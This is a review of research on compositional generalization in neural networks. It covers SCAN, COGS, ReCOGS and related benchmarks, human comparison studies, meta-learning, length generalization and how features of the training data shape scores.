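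On ReaSCAN, also from 2021, Wu and colleagues tested a network that represents the objects as a graph and passes information between them. It scored 99% on a random split but only 42% on red squares, where the colour is always needed to find the target. This type of network had averaged 80% on red squares in gSCAN. On ReaSCAN, it also scored 92% on yellow squares, 87% on small cylinders, 70% on new pairs of objects and 53% on new pairs of relations. The decoys account for much of the difficulty. On a random split of commands with two relative clauses, the older gSCAN baseline scored 53% with the decoys and 90% when Wu and colleagues replaced them with random objects.

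### COGS: known words and known phrases in new positions

COGS tests two kinds of new combination. Lexical generalization means using a known word in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as the subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test includes it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Structural generalization means using a known kind of phrase in a new position. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), and the test includes them as subjects ("The cake on the table burned").

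In 2020, Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two kinds of recurrent network. All three scored 96 to 99% on new sentences of the kinds seen in training. On kinds of sentences held out of training, the transformer averaged 35% and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%. A transformer five times larger did no better.

The averages combine very different results for structural and lexical items. Accuracy was at or near zero on every kind of structural item. Since 18 of the 21 kinds are lexical and each kind has 1,000 test items, the transformer's average of about 35% means it must have got about 35 × 21/18 ≈ 41% of the lexical items right. It did best on turning active sentences into passive ones, with close to 100% accuracy in every run.

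*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates. That fits the SCAN results, in which a network could put a new verb into "around right" once it had learned the phrase. But the structural evidence is narrower than the three kinds suggest. Two of them require deeper nesting than training did, so they test productivity. Only one, the phrase in subject position, tests a new combination of structures at familiar depths.

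### People on a similar task

Lake and Baroni had assumed that people would find the "jump" test easy. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, put a similar task to 30 adults, recruited online. The commands consisted of invented words and the answers of coloured circles. Four words each stood for one colour. The other three were functions, and the computer assigned words and colours at random for each person. In one assignment:

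- dax → RED, wif → GREEN, lug → BLUE
- dax fep → RED RED RED (*fep* repeats a colour three times)
- wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN (*blicket* puts the second colour between two copies of the first)
- dax kiki lug → BLUE RED (*kiki* swaps its two sides)

To answer "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a person has to translate the phrases on either side of *kiki* into GREEN RED GREEN and BLUE, then swap them to get BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. The fourth colour word, "zup", had the same role as "jump" in SCAN. People saw it only on its own during study, but every test command contained it. They learned from 14 examples, two for each function, which stayed on the screen during the test so that people didn't have to memorize them.

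People correctly answered 84.3% of the commands that used one function and 76.0% of those that combined functions. On commands that needed a longer answer than any example, they scored 72.5%. These figures exclude five people who missed attention checks and about 13% of the remaining data, which came from people who had not mastered the examples. Without any exclusions, the overall score was 72.0%. Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks, trained on the same 14 examples, never got more than 2.5% right.

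About a quarter of human errors came from translating each word into exactly one circle, as if the functions were colour words too. In 23% of the errors on commands with *kiki*, people joined the two sides without swapping them. So people do not apply rules as strictly as the classical argument suggests, though their lapses are easier to understand than a network's failure to jump after running when it can jump after walking.

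The comparison with networks is not quite fair. Lake and colleagues chose invented words and an un-English word order so that knowing English would help little, but the adults still had years of practice at following instructions. The networks started from random weights and had only 14 examples. In the same year, *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) reported that a network designed for this kind of problem beat the human score on part of the task, so the small number of examples did not make success there impossible.

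### Giving a network practice

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a network some of the practice it lacked. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small learning problems in order to get better at learning. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, works like this:

1. A program invents a small language, with its own colour words and functions.
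2. The network, an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, receives 14 example commands with their answers, together with a new command.
3. It answers, and training adjusts its connections towards the target answer.
4. The program invents another language, and so on through 100,000 of them.

At test time the connections stay fixed. The network gets the examples from the human study as part of its input and has to work out the language from those alone. The most systematic of ten trained networks got every test command right when it gave its most probable answer. When it chose among answers according to their probabilities, it scored 82.4%, against 80.7% for people. (The human figures match those of 2019 so closely that they apparently come from the same participants.)

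The network also made human-like errors, but Lake and Baroni had put such errors into the training targets at about the human rate, which weakens this as evidence. The match was also loose, since one-to-one translations made up 56% of the network's errors and 24% of people's.

They then applied the method to SCAN and COGS. Here the program did not invent languages but changed the meanings of words within the existing one, so that the network had to read the meaning of a verb from the examples each time. Alongside it they trained the same kind of transformer in the usual way. On SCAN, the results compare with the earlier ones as follows:

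| Network | "Jump" | "Around right" | "Opposite right" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent, 2018 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Convolutional, 2019 | 69.2% | 56.7% | not tested |
| Transformer, 2023 | 0.7% | 48.9% | 0% |
| Transformer with meta-learning, 2023 | 99.8% | 99.96% | 99.94% |

Without meta-learning, the transformer did no better on the "jump" split than the recurrent networks of 2018 and far worse than the convolutional network. More advanced architectures have not always done better on these splits.

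The meta-learning network got 99.1% of the lexical items in COGS right. The ordinary transformer got 93.9%, more than twice the most that Kim and Linzen's transformer could have scored in 2020. Much of the original lexical gap was therefore not a fixed limit of the architecture. The meta-learning network got every item wrong on COGS's three structural kinds of generalization and on SCAN's length split.

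This answers the claim that an ordinary network cannot combine words systematically, but how widely the answer applies depends on the practice problems. To shuffle the meanings of SCAN's verbs, someone has to know which words are verbs, and the "jump" split partly tested whether a network would discover that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run". Discussing an earlier version of meta-learning in 2020, Ruis and colleagues pointed out that it was unclear how to design such practice for gSCAN, where words do not correspond one-to-one with actions. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new problem resembles the practice problems as a whole, even if the particular combination is new. The method does not by itself extend to kinds of generalization it has not practised.

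### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Training on many invented languages has remained effective. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on SCAN for a model trained on randomly generated grammars and given a library of SCAN's patterns at test time. Transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on new templates. Adding the same library before their training examples made them worse on the splits that hold back words.

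Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, used a simpler method to help a small transformer. Before training, a program replaced some words with numbered slots, so that commands with different verbs could become the same template. The transformer then scored 47.8% on "jump" and about 20% on "around right". The 47.8% is modest because slots remove much of the difficulty of an unfamiliar verb.

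Withholding "jump" from SCAN training does not make it a new word for large language models, because it appears many times in their earlier training data. Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that, based on preliminary experiments, systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two open language models on SCAN and COGS: Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, and Qwen-2.5-7B, from Alibaba. They compared two ways of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each next piece of the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers and receives a reward for each. Fu and Liu had it write eight answers to every command, with a reward *r* of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, and then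 compared each answer with the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the eight answers' rewards. If two of the eight are right, the right answers get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them about how to answer that command.

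| Model and test | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, SCAN "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, SCAN "turn left" | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama, COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Qwen, COGS | 82.1% | 83.2% |

Reinforcement learning helped a little every time. A second reward, which gave partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern, made little difference on these tests. On CFQ, a benchmark that asks for database queries, Fu and Liu also gave the models ten tries at each question. The models got at least one try right about equally often after either kind of training (83.3% and 83.4% on the hardest split), although reinforcement learning was ahead on the first try. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce, without adding many new ones.

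The "turn left" scores are strikingly low. Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network, with a single layer of 100 units, scored 90.3% on the same split in 2018, though it was the best of 180 candidates. The COGS scores are much higher than those of 2020, but a model that got every lexical item right and every structural item wrong would score 18/21, or 85.7%. If Fu and Liu's test items keep the original proportions, their overall scores are compatible with no progress on structure. Both models are small, date from 2024 and are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to how the leading models would do on the same tests.

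## Longer sequences: what productivity tests measure

Lake and Baroni's meta-learning method solved nearly all of SCAN's new "jump" commands but none of the commands in its length split. Networks have also had trouble with longer or deeper items in PCFG SET and COGS. A network can fail on such items because it combines the parts wrongly, or for more mundane reasons, such as writing the end marker too soon.

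### SCAN's length split

In 2018, Lake and Baroni trained networks on answers of up to 22 actions and tested them on answers of 24 to 48. The best network on this test, a small one with attention and a single layer of 50 units, averaged 20.8%. The larger network that did best across all their experiments scored 13.8%. Nearly all its correct answers had 24 or 25 actions, and its accuracy dropped sharply at 26, which is odd if length is the only difficulty.

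SCAN's grammar suggests an explanation, since the cut at 22 actions keeps phrases such as "jump around left thrice" out of training. Counting the test commands that contain one gives:

| Actions needed | Test commands | Commands with a missing phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 336 | 8 |
| 25 | 448 | 192 |
| 26 | 512 | 512 |
| 27 to 48 | 2,624 | 2,432 |

At 26 actions, every command contains a phrase that was missing from training. At 24 and 25 actions, the commands with a missing phrase have at most seven words. The larger network solved only commands of eight or nine words at those two lengths, so all the commands it solved there must have been made of familiar phrases. The sharp drop at 26 therefore probably has more to do with the missing phrase than with one extra action. Length still mattered, though. The larger network scored below 19.8% (776/3,920), which it would have reached by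 solving every command without a missing phrase.

### Telling the network when to stop

To find out how many errors came from stopping too early, Lake and Baroni repeated the test with an "oracle" that supplied the correct length. Until the answer had the right number of actions, whenever the network's highest-ranked output was the end marker, the program used the second-ranked output instead.

The oracle raised the best network's accuracy from 20.8% to 60.2%, so about half of its errors disappeared once it could no longer stop too early. The larger network's accuracy rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%, so most of its errors included wrong actions. Even with the oracle, the best network's accuracy ranged from 95.8% on commands that need 24 actions to 22.8% on those that need 48.

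The oracle can also hide a failure to compose. The answer to "jump around left thrice" is LTURN JUMP twelve times. A network that ignores "thrice" and keeps repeating LTURN JUMP will get this right if the oracle stops it after 24 actions, because the length gives it the information it should have taken from "thrice". The 60.2% may therefore overstate how well the network composed.

### The end marker in training

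In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) also removed the end-of-sequence (EOS) marker from training. They made new splits with longer training answers, so that training included some of the missing phrases. Each column below gives a recurrent network's accuracy on answers longer than any in its training set.

| Training and test | Trained on up to 22 actions | Up to 26 | Up to 40 |
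| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End marker in training, no oracle | 16% | 61% | 85% |
| End marker in training, oracle at test | 18% | 71% | 95% |
| No end marker in training, oracle at test | 61% | 83% | 100% |

On the original split, the oracle alone added two points, and leaving the end marker out of training added another 43. Learning when to stop had apparently changed how the network produced actions. Newman and colleagues found that once the end marker became the most likely next symbol, the decoder's internal states stayed in one small region, which they call a length attractor. When the oracle forced it to continue, a network trained with the end marker tended to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones. The states of the network trained without an end marker kept moving, and it often succeeded, partly because of the oracle, by repeating the last few actions until a "thrice" command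 was complete.

The effect was also large when networks had to close nested brackets in sequences about ten times as long as those in training. Networks trained with an end marker scored 60 to 68%, and networks trained without one scored 86 to 98%. In German-to-English translation there was no consistent difference, which Newman and colleagues suspect is because real sentences contain other clues to their length. Leaving out the marker helps researchers study the problem but doesn't solve it, since a network trained without one never stops by itself.

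### Positions

A transformer processes the symbols of a sequence together, so it needs an extra signal for their order. In the original design, each symbol carries a code for its absolute position. If no training answer is longer than 22 actions, the decoder is not trained on the code for position 30. Relative encodings use the distance between two symbols instead, so "three places back" is encoded the same way anywhere in a sequence.

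*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) compared the two kinds of encoding on Newman and colleagues' splits. It also tested a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of learning separate weights for each layer. In the table, the number of training commands with a missing phrase comes from SCAN's grammar, and the scores are medians of five runs.

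| Longest training answer | Training commands with a formerly missing phrase | Absolute positions | Relative positions | Relative positions, Universal Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 24 | 8 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| 25 | 200 | 19% | 31% | 71% |
| 26 | 712 | 29% | 61% | 100% |
| 27 | 1,160 | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The scores of 20% and 12% in the top two rows almost exactly match the share of test commands that avoid phrases missing from the original training set. On the original split, that share is 19.8%. With training answers of up to 24 actions, the test set shrinks to 3,584 commands, and the share is 12.5% (448 commands). Relative positions seem to have let the networks cope with the extra length, but the networks still seem to have failed on nearly every command with "around left thrice" or its variants. Csordás and colleagues also conclude from these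 low scores that the remaining problem is unseen combinations. If so, SCAN's length split mainly tests systematicity in these networks.

### PCFG SET and COGS

PCFG SET has a separate test of productivity. Hupkes and colleagues trained networks on inputs with up to eight string operations and tested them on inputs with nine or more. The training inputs averaged 4.3 operations and the test inputs 11.5, with a maximum of 35. The recurrent network scored 30%, compared with 79% on an ordinary test. The convolutional network scored 31%, compared with 85%, and the transformer 50%, compared with 92%.

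Longer inputs are harder even when training includes them, because each operation is another chance to make a mistake. Hupkes and colleagues therefore compared inputs with the same number of operations across the two tests. At every length, the transformer did worse when its training inputs had at most eight operations. The other two models did about equally badly in both tests, so much of their difficulty was with long inputs in general.

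Stopping too early was a minor cause of errors here. If a network produces correct symbols but stops too soon, its output is contained in the correct answer. This was true of only 22% of the recurrent network's errors, 6% of the convolutional network's and 8% of the transformer's.

Training time made a bigger difference. Csordás and colleagues raised the transformer's score from 50% to 65% by training it for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25. A Universal Transformer with relative positions reached 85%. The same changes raised the score on PCFG SET's systematicity test from 72% to 87% and then to 96%, so their benefit was not specific to length.

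On COGS, the original networks scored at or near zero on deeper nesting. Their training stopped once the loss, a measure of error, was no longer improving on ordinary validation sentences. This is common practice, but nearly every network gets close to 100% on those sentences, so they are a poor measure of progress on new structures. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code, the transformer's overall score rose from 35% to 65%. Other changes, including how the code scales the numbers that represent words and positions, raised it to 81%. Relative positions made little difference to the score (80% without them, 81% with them). However, a model could score up to 85.7% without getting a single structural item right, so the 81% may include no progress on deeper nesting.

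COGS also names each variable after a word's position, so a test sentence longer than any in training can require a name, such as x₄₀, that appears in no training answer. A network may process the nesting correctly and still fail to produce a name it has never had to output. Vegner and colleagues report that a revised version, ReCOGS, separates length from depth and loosens the link between variable names and positions, and that the original models do much better on its structural items.

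### What solved the length split

By 2022, several systems had solved or nearly solved SCAN's length split, each with more help than the original networks had.

Liu, An and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions*, reached 100% with LANE, a model with variables built into the network. One part of the model finds a phrase that it can translate, and another part translates the phrase and stores the result in memory. Suppose the model has already replaced the two verb phrases in a command with variables, leaving "$x after $y twice". It translates "$y twice" by repeating whatever it has stored for $y, and saves the result under $y again, which leaves "$x after $y". Each step is therefore short, however long the final answer becomes. LANE also needed a curriculum that went from short commands to long ones, and without it the model scored zero on every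 SCAN test.

Liu and colleagues classify the length split as a test of systematicity, which fits the counts above. To test productivity, they extended SCAN so that training commands contain "and" at most twice, while test commands contain it up to nine times. LANE's accuracy stayed perfect as commands grew longer. They also report that an earlier program-synthesis system scored 100% on the original length split, but its designers had supplied a general form for the grammar it had to find.

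In *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (Jiang and Bansal, 2021), a transformer learned to keep count as it wrote. For "walk left thrice", training supplied two extra sequences alongside the actions:

- Actions: LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK
- Repetitions still to come: 2 2 1 1 0 0
- Actions left in this repetition: 1 0 1 0 1 0

At test time, the transformer had to predict all three sequences itself. Its accuracy on longer answers rose from 0% to 100%. A program produces the counts, but someone who knows SCAN's structure had to decide first what to count.

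The best-known solution needs no training on SCAN at all. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave worked examples to code-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Eight examples showed how to break a command into smaller ones, and 14 showed how to translate commands into actions. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the procedure is:

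1. The model lists the smaller commands: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. It translates "look right".
3. A program adds that answer to the prompt, and the model uses it to translate "look around right".
4. This continues until the model has translated the whole command.

With least-to-most prompting, the model scored 99.7% on the length split. With chain-of-thought prompting, which used the same 14 translation examples but didn't break commands into shorter ones, it scored 16.2%. In six of its 13 errors with least-to-most prompting, the model misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and in the other seven it treated "after" as "and".

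Zhou and colleagues chose translation examples that cover the meaning of every SCAN command. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) explains that eight breakdown examples are enough because SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules. One of the eight breaks down "look around right thrice", a kind of phrase missing from the original training set. The model also wrote its answers in Python shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script then expanded, so it never had to write 48 actions one by one. Chain-of-thought prompting used the same shorthand, so the shorthand alone does not explain the high score. But the 99.7% measures how well the model applied a method it had been shown, which is easier than discovering SCAN's rules from examples.

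Zhou and colleagues also tested length on a task that avoids SCAN's problem of missing phrases. The model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, so "thinking, machine" gives "ge". The examples it was given had two or three words. With least-to-most prompting, accuracy fell from 94% on four-word lists to 74% on twelve-word lists, mostly because the model dropped or added a letter. With chain-of-thought prompting, it fell from 84% to 32%.

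### Which tasks transformers can extend

Since 2024, researchers have developed a theory meant to predict whether a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. The central idea is that it should if one simple program solves the task at every length. An early version, the RASP-L conjecture, used a small programming language designed to resemble what transformers compute. The main version now uses C-RASP, a language whose programs count how many symbols so far meet a condition and compare the counts. For example, a single program can decide whether a string of any length has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the totals. C-RASP has no program for parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s), because comparing counts does not show whether a count is odd.

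*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) links C-RASP programs to transformers through the "limit transformer", an idealized network that works for inputs of any length. Every C-RASP program has an equivalent limit transformer. If a limit transformer can do a task, an idealized form of training on short inputs eventually produces a network that also works on longer ones. In experiments, whether transformers succeeded on longer inputs largely matched whether a C-RASP program could solve the task. They failed on some tasks that a very simple machine with a fixed number of internal states could solve.

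*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantee concerns a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs, which converge on the same method in the limit. The guarantee does not specify when this happens. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far but points out that it sets no bound on how long the training inputs must be or how many examples are necessary. For some tasks that C-RASP can express, the number might be astronomical. So we cannot tell from the theory whether training on sequences of up to 22 actions should be enough for SCAN's 48.

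The parity task also shows that networks can fail on longer inputs even when those inputs contain no new combinations. A person can determine whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s by reading one symbol at a time and remembering whether the count so far is odd or even. There are two symbols and two possible states of the count, and short strings already include all four pairings of symbol and state. Longer strings only repeat these pairings, yet transformers trained on short strings typically fail on longer ones.

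### Is productivity necessary or sufficient?

The SCAN results support the claim by Qi and colleagues that productivity is neither necessary for systematic generalization nor sufficient to measure it. The meta-learning network did well on new "jump" commands but failed on all longer answers, including the 776 that need only familiar phrases. The transformers with relative positions apparently handled longer answers but not the missing phrases. Qi and colleagues add that on their own task, models did much worse than on an ordinary test, even at lengths covered in training.

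Defenders of length tests can reply that the whole point of having rules is that they apply without limit. Vegner and colleagues recall the old description of language as the "infinite use of finite means". SCAN's rule for "and" applies to phrases of any length. If a network joins two phrases correctly when the answer has 22 actions but fails when it has 25, it has learned something narrower than the rule. Lake and Baroni considered the length split a fair test for this reason.

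This is a good argument against a network that fails abruptly. A gradual decline is harder to interpret, because a network that applies the right rule with occasional slips will also do worse on longer answers. If it gets each action right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it will get about 82% of ten-action answers right (0.98¹⁰) but only about 38% of 48-action answers (0.98⁴⁸). People make slips too, and Lake and Baroni did not expect them to manage very long sequences either.

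Vegner and colleagues also connect productivity to Hadley's three levels of systematicity. They conjecture that weak systematicity gives no productivity, because a sentence of unseen length must put at least one word in a new position. They expect quasi-systematicity to give partial productivity, since it covers certain embedded clauses, and strong systematicity to give full productivity. If these are the only levels, full productivity requires strong systematicity.

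The step about weak systematicity depends on what counts as a position. Hadley meant grammatical positions such as subject and object, and a string of simple sentences joined by "and" can grow without putting any word in a new one. A longer sentence always fills a new position if positions are places in the word order, such as the tenth word. The issue doesn't arise for SCAN's length split, because only its answers get longer.

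The conclusion also depends on what "full" means. A learner might process "John loves Mary and John loves Mary and …" at any length but, having seen "Mary" only as an object, be unable to process "Mary loves John". It would be productive without limit in one sense, but not strongly systematic. Vegner and colleagues could answer that this learner is not fully productive either, since it fails on some sentences. But if full productivity means handling every sentence of the language, it includes handling words in new roles by definition, and it requires strong systematicity for that reason rather than because of length.

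## When a low score comes from the dataset

In SCAN's "jump" split, training includes only three verbs that behave like "jump": "walk", "look" and "run". In COGS, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur in training only as objects. A network that fails on the missing combinations may be unable to recombine parts, or the training data may contain too little evidence that the parts are interchangeable. Since 2022, several groups have tried to distinguish these explanations by changing the training data and keeping the test the same.

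### More verbs for SCAN

In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" to SCAN's training set. The new verbs follow the same rules as "walk", so "swim twice" becomes SWIM SWIM. "Jump" still appeared just once, as a one-word command, and the 7,706 test commands stayed the same. Patel and colleagues dropped old examples to make room for the new ones, so the training set did not grow. With 100 verbs in about 13,200 examples, each verb was much rarer than "walk" was in the original.

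Ordinary transformers and recurrent networks had scored close to zero on "jump", but their scores rose to nearly perfect as the number of verbs increased. With enough verbs, a transformer needed only about 2,000 training examples. On a larger test with ten held-out verbs instead of one, the best transformer scored 94.5%.

A transformer also scored nearly perfectly on the "jump" test, without any new verbs, when Patel and colleagues made WALK the correct action for "jump" in both training and test. The word "jump" still appeared only on its own in training, so the main obstacle must have been that the action JUMP originally never appeared in a longer training answer. Lake and Baroni had suspected this when they compared "jump" with "turn left".

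A network stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In the networks trained with more verbs, the embedding of "jump" was closer to those of the other verbs by three measures of distance. Patel and colleagues offer this only as a possible reason for the higher scores, and they leave open why the embeddings are closer.

Patel and colleagues found further evidence that the dataset can cause a low score. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs, with 200 examples of each, and then continued training on the original SCAN data. When this second stage updated the whole network, the transformer did very poorly on "jump". When it updated only the embeddings and the output layer, the score was nearly perfect. The rest of the network had already learned rules that work for any verb, so the transformer only had to learn that "jump" was a verb. Updating the whole network on the original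 data apparently replaced those rules with narrower ones.

The new verbs have to appear in enough commands. In one skewed training set, 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, 30% in ten, and the rest in one. Networks trained on this set did badly, although milder skew did no harm. Larger transformers also tended to do worse on "jump", even though every size was nearly perfect on SCAN's random split. On such a small dataset, a larger network may memorize the training examples. Adding verbs reduced this problem.

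The number of similar words in training also helps to explain why networks handle new words better in COGS than in SCAN. COGS has three words that appear only on their own in training: a verb, a common noun and a proper noun. The training set also contains 80 other verbs, 40 other common nouns and 20 other proper nouns. When Patel and colleagues removed some of these other words but kept the training set at 2,500 examples, accuracy on the three held-out words fell.

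These results refute the claim that ordinary networks cannot extend SCAN's rules to a new verb, but the networks still needed far more verbs than people seem to need. The adults in the coloured-circle study succeeded with three other colour words, though they also had a lifetime of practice with language.

### How evenly the verbs are spread

*Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, by Wold, Charpentier and Simon, replaces the number of verbs with a measure of how evenly the training data uses them. Their version of SCAN has eight verbs, and every command joins two phrases. If "jump" is the restricted verb, it can come after "and" in training but never before it, and in the test it comes before. In commands joined by "after", the two positions are reversed. This restriction is milder than SCAN's own "jump" split, because training includes phrases such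 as "jump twice".

The measure is the entropy of the verbs in the place where "jump" can occur:

H = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*)

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of training commands that have verb *v* in that place. If the verb there is always "jump", H is 0. If all eight verbs are equally common, H is 3 bits, the maximum.

Transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks all did poorly when the entropy H was 1 bit, and did better as it increased. The transformer performed similarly with 3,000 and 6,000 different training examples at the same entropy. A network designed to treat all verbs as interchangeable solved the task at every entropy level, including zero, so a learner with the right assumption built in could still solve the task from low-entropy data.

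Entropy is only part of the explanation, however. In this design, a dataset has 2 bits of entropy if it uses either four verbs equally often or all eight, with "jump" in about 63% of the commands and the other seven sharing the rest. The transformer scored about 80% with four verbs and close to 100% with eight, so missing verbs seem to have lowered its score more than rare ones did.

The same formula shows how little the skewed data of Patel and colleagues varied. With 100 verbs in those proportions, the entropy of the longer commands is only about 3.8 bits, the same as with 14 equally common verbs.

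### Incidental details of COGS

Many logical notations could express the target meanings in COGS. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) tested whether the choice of notation had lowered the scores.

The variable x₁ is written as three symbols, an x, an underscore and a 1, and the first two are redundant. After a comma, the training answers have an x 44,846 times but "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. This may bias a network towards writing an x where a name belongs. Removing the x and the underscore raised a transformer's accuracy from 74.4% to 91.9% on sentences where a name moves from subject to object.

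Sentence length also lowered scores, partly because long sentences need variable names that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which produced longer examples with no deeper nesting. Scores on deeply nested sentences rose from near zero for clauses, and from below 10% for phrases like "in the bottle in the box", to above the best published results. Most of the apparent failure with depth was therefore caused by length.

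Phrases in subject position were harder to explain. Because variable numbers follow word position, a phrase like "on the plate" always has fairly high numbers in training, and its term never comes first in its part of the answer. For "The cake on the table burned", the network has to put that term first and attach it to x₁. None of the answers that Wu and colleagues examined did this.

One change to the COGS training data moved the object to the front of some sentences, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent". Another inserted "um" at random, which shifts the position numbers of the words that follow. A third added participial phrases, such as "painting the spaceship" in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". COGS normally marks a phrase like "on the plate" with the symbol "nmod". The participial phrases had their own symbol, "acl", in one version and shared "nmod" in another.

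| Change to the training data | Recurrent network | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Some objects moved to the front | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Objects moved and "um" added | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Participial phrases with their own symbol | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| Participial phrases with the shared symbol | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the original zeros were mostly due to the way COGS names its variables. Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, numbers variables randomly, removes the redundant symbols, and includes the longer examples, the moved objects and the "um"s. An answer is correct if it can be made to match the expected one by renaming variables and reordering terms. On phrases in subject position, the recurrent network averaged 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. Random numbering made other parts of the benchmark harder. Both models did much better when the numbers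 matched word positions again, so the original notation had both helped and hindered them.

In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller (2022) had already found evidence that notation cannot be the only problem. They replaced the logical forms in COGS with syntax trees in one version and part-of-speech tags in another. Ordinary sequence-to-sequence models still did well on lexical generalization and struggled with structural generalization, while models with sentence structure built in handled both.

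### Type diversity

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) argues that COGS has too few kinds of noun phrase. It defines the type diversity of a category as the number of different rules that can build a member of it. "A cat" and "the mice" come from the same rule, which combines an article with a noun. "A cat on a mat" needs another rule, so it adds to the diversity of noun phrases. "A dog on a mat" then adds nothing because it uses the same rule. Each word counts as a rule of its own, so a new verb adds one to the diversity of verbs.

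By this count, COGS has only three kinds of noun phrase: proper nouns, simple phrases like "a cat", and phrases like "a cat on a mat". Its word categories are much more diverse, with 20 to about 400 members each. Previous studies compared lexical and structural generalization without correcting for this difference.

#### The participial-phrase test

Moisio and colleagues suspected that the participial phrases in the ReCOGS experiments had helped by adding a new kind of noun phrase. To check this, they repeated the experiment and then removed the phrases from objects, leaving them only in subjects. The table gives a transformer's accuracy on phrases like "the cake on the table" in subject position.

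| Participial phrases in training | With their own symbol | With the shared symbol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| In subjects and objects | 32.0% | 83.8% |
| In subjects only | 0.2% | 81.8% |

Without participial phrases in objects, the score fell from 32.0% to 0.2%, even though the training set still had participial phrases in subjects. If the difficulty lay in word order and variable numbers, the phrases in subjects should have been enough, because they put a modifier near the start of the sentence and attach it to a low-numbered variable. The original training set lacks such examples, and phrases in objects don't supply them. The 32.0% had a standard deviation of 17.6 points between runs, but 0.2% is well below that range.

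Type diversity is a better explanation. When the training data includes both "a cat on a mat" and "a cat chasing a mouse" as objects, the network has evidence that they belong to the same category. If "a cat chasing a mouse" also appears as a subject, perhaps "a cat on a mat" can be one too. When participial phrases appear only in subjects, the two kinds of phrase never share a position, so the training data gives little reason to connect them.

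The last column is a useful check. With the shared symbol, "painting" works like a new preposition alongside "on" and "in". Training then already includes this kind of phrase in subject position, so the test requires only lexical generalization to a different word in the phrase. Having the phrases in subjects alone was nearly as good as having them in both places.

The test rules out word order as the main reason participial phrases helped, but word order still matters. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, moving objects to the front raised the transformer's score from 0% to 18.6%, even though it adds no new kind of noun phrase.

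#### More kinds of phrase in COGS

Moisio and colleagues then made the noun phrases more varied, one step at a time. They used a slightly different notation for the answers and enlarged the original training set by 60% so that its size would not confound the comparison. The extra examples used the same structures with different words and did not help, with the score going from 2.1% to 1.7%. Each row below includes the additions in the rows above it.

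| Training data | Accuracy on phrases in subject position |
| --- | --- |
| Enlarged original | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases in subjects | 6.2% |
| Participial phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| Seven more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Moisio and colleagues predicted that adding verb tenses would not help much, because tenses do not make noun phrases more diverse. The four-point gain was indeed less than half the standard deviation between runs. The other additions all helped, and none of them put a phrase like "on the plate" in a subject.

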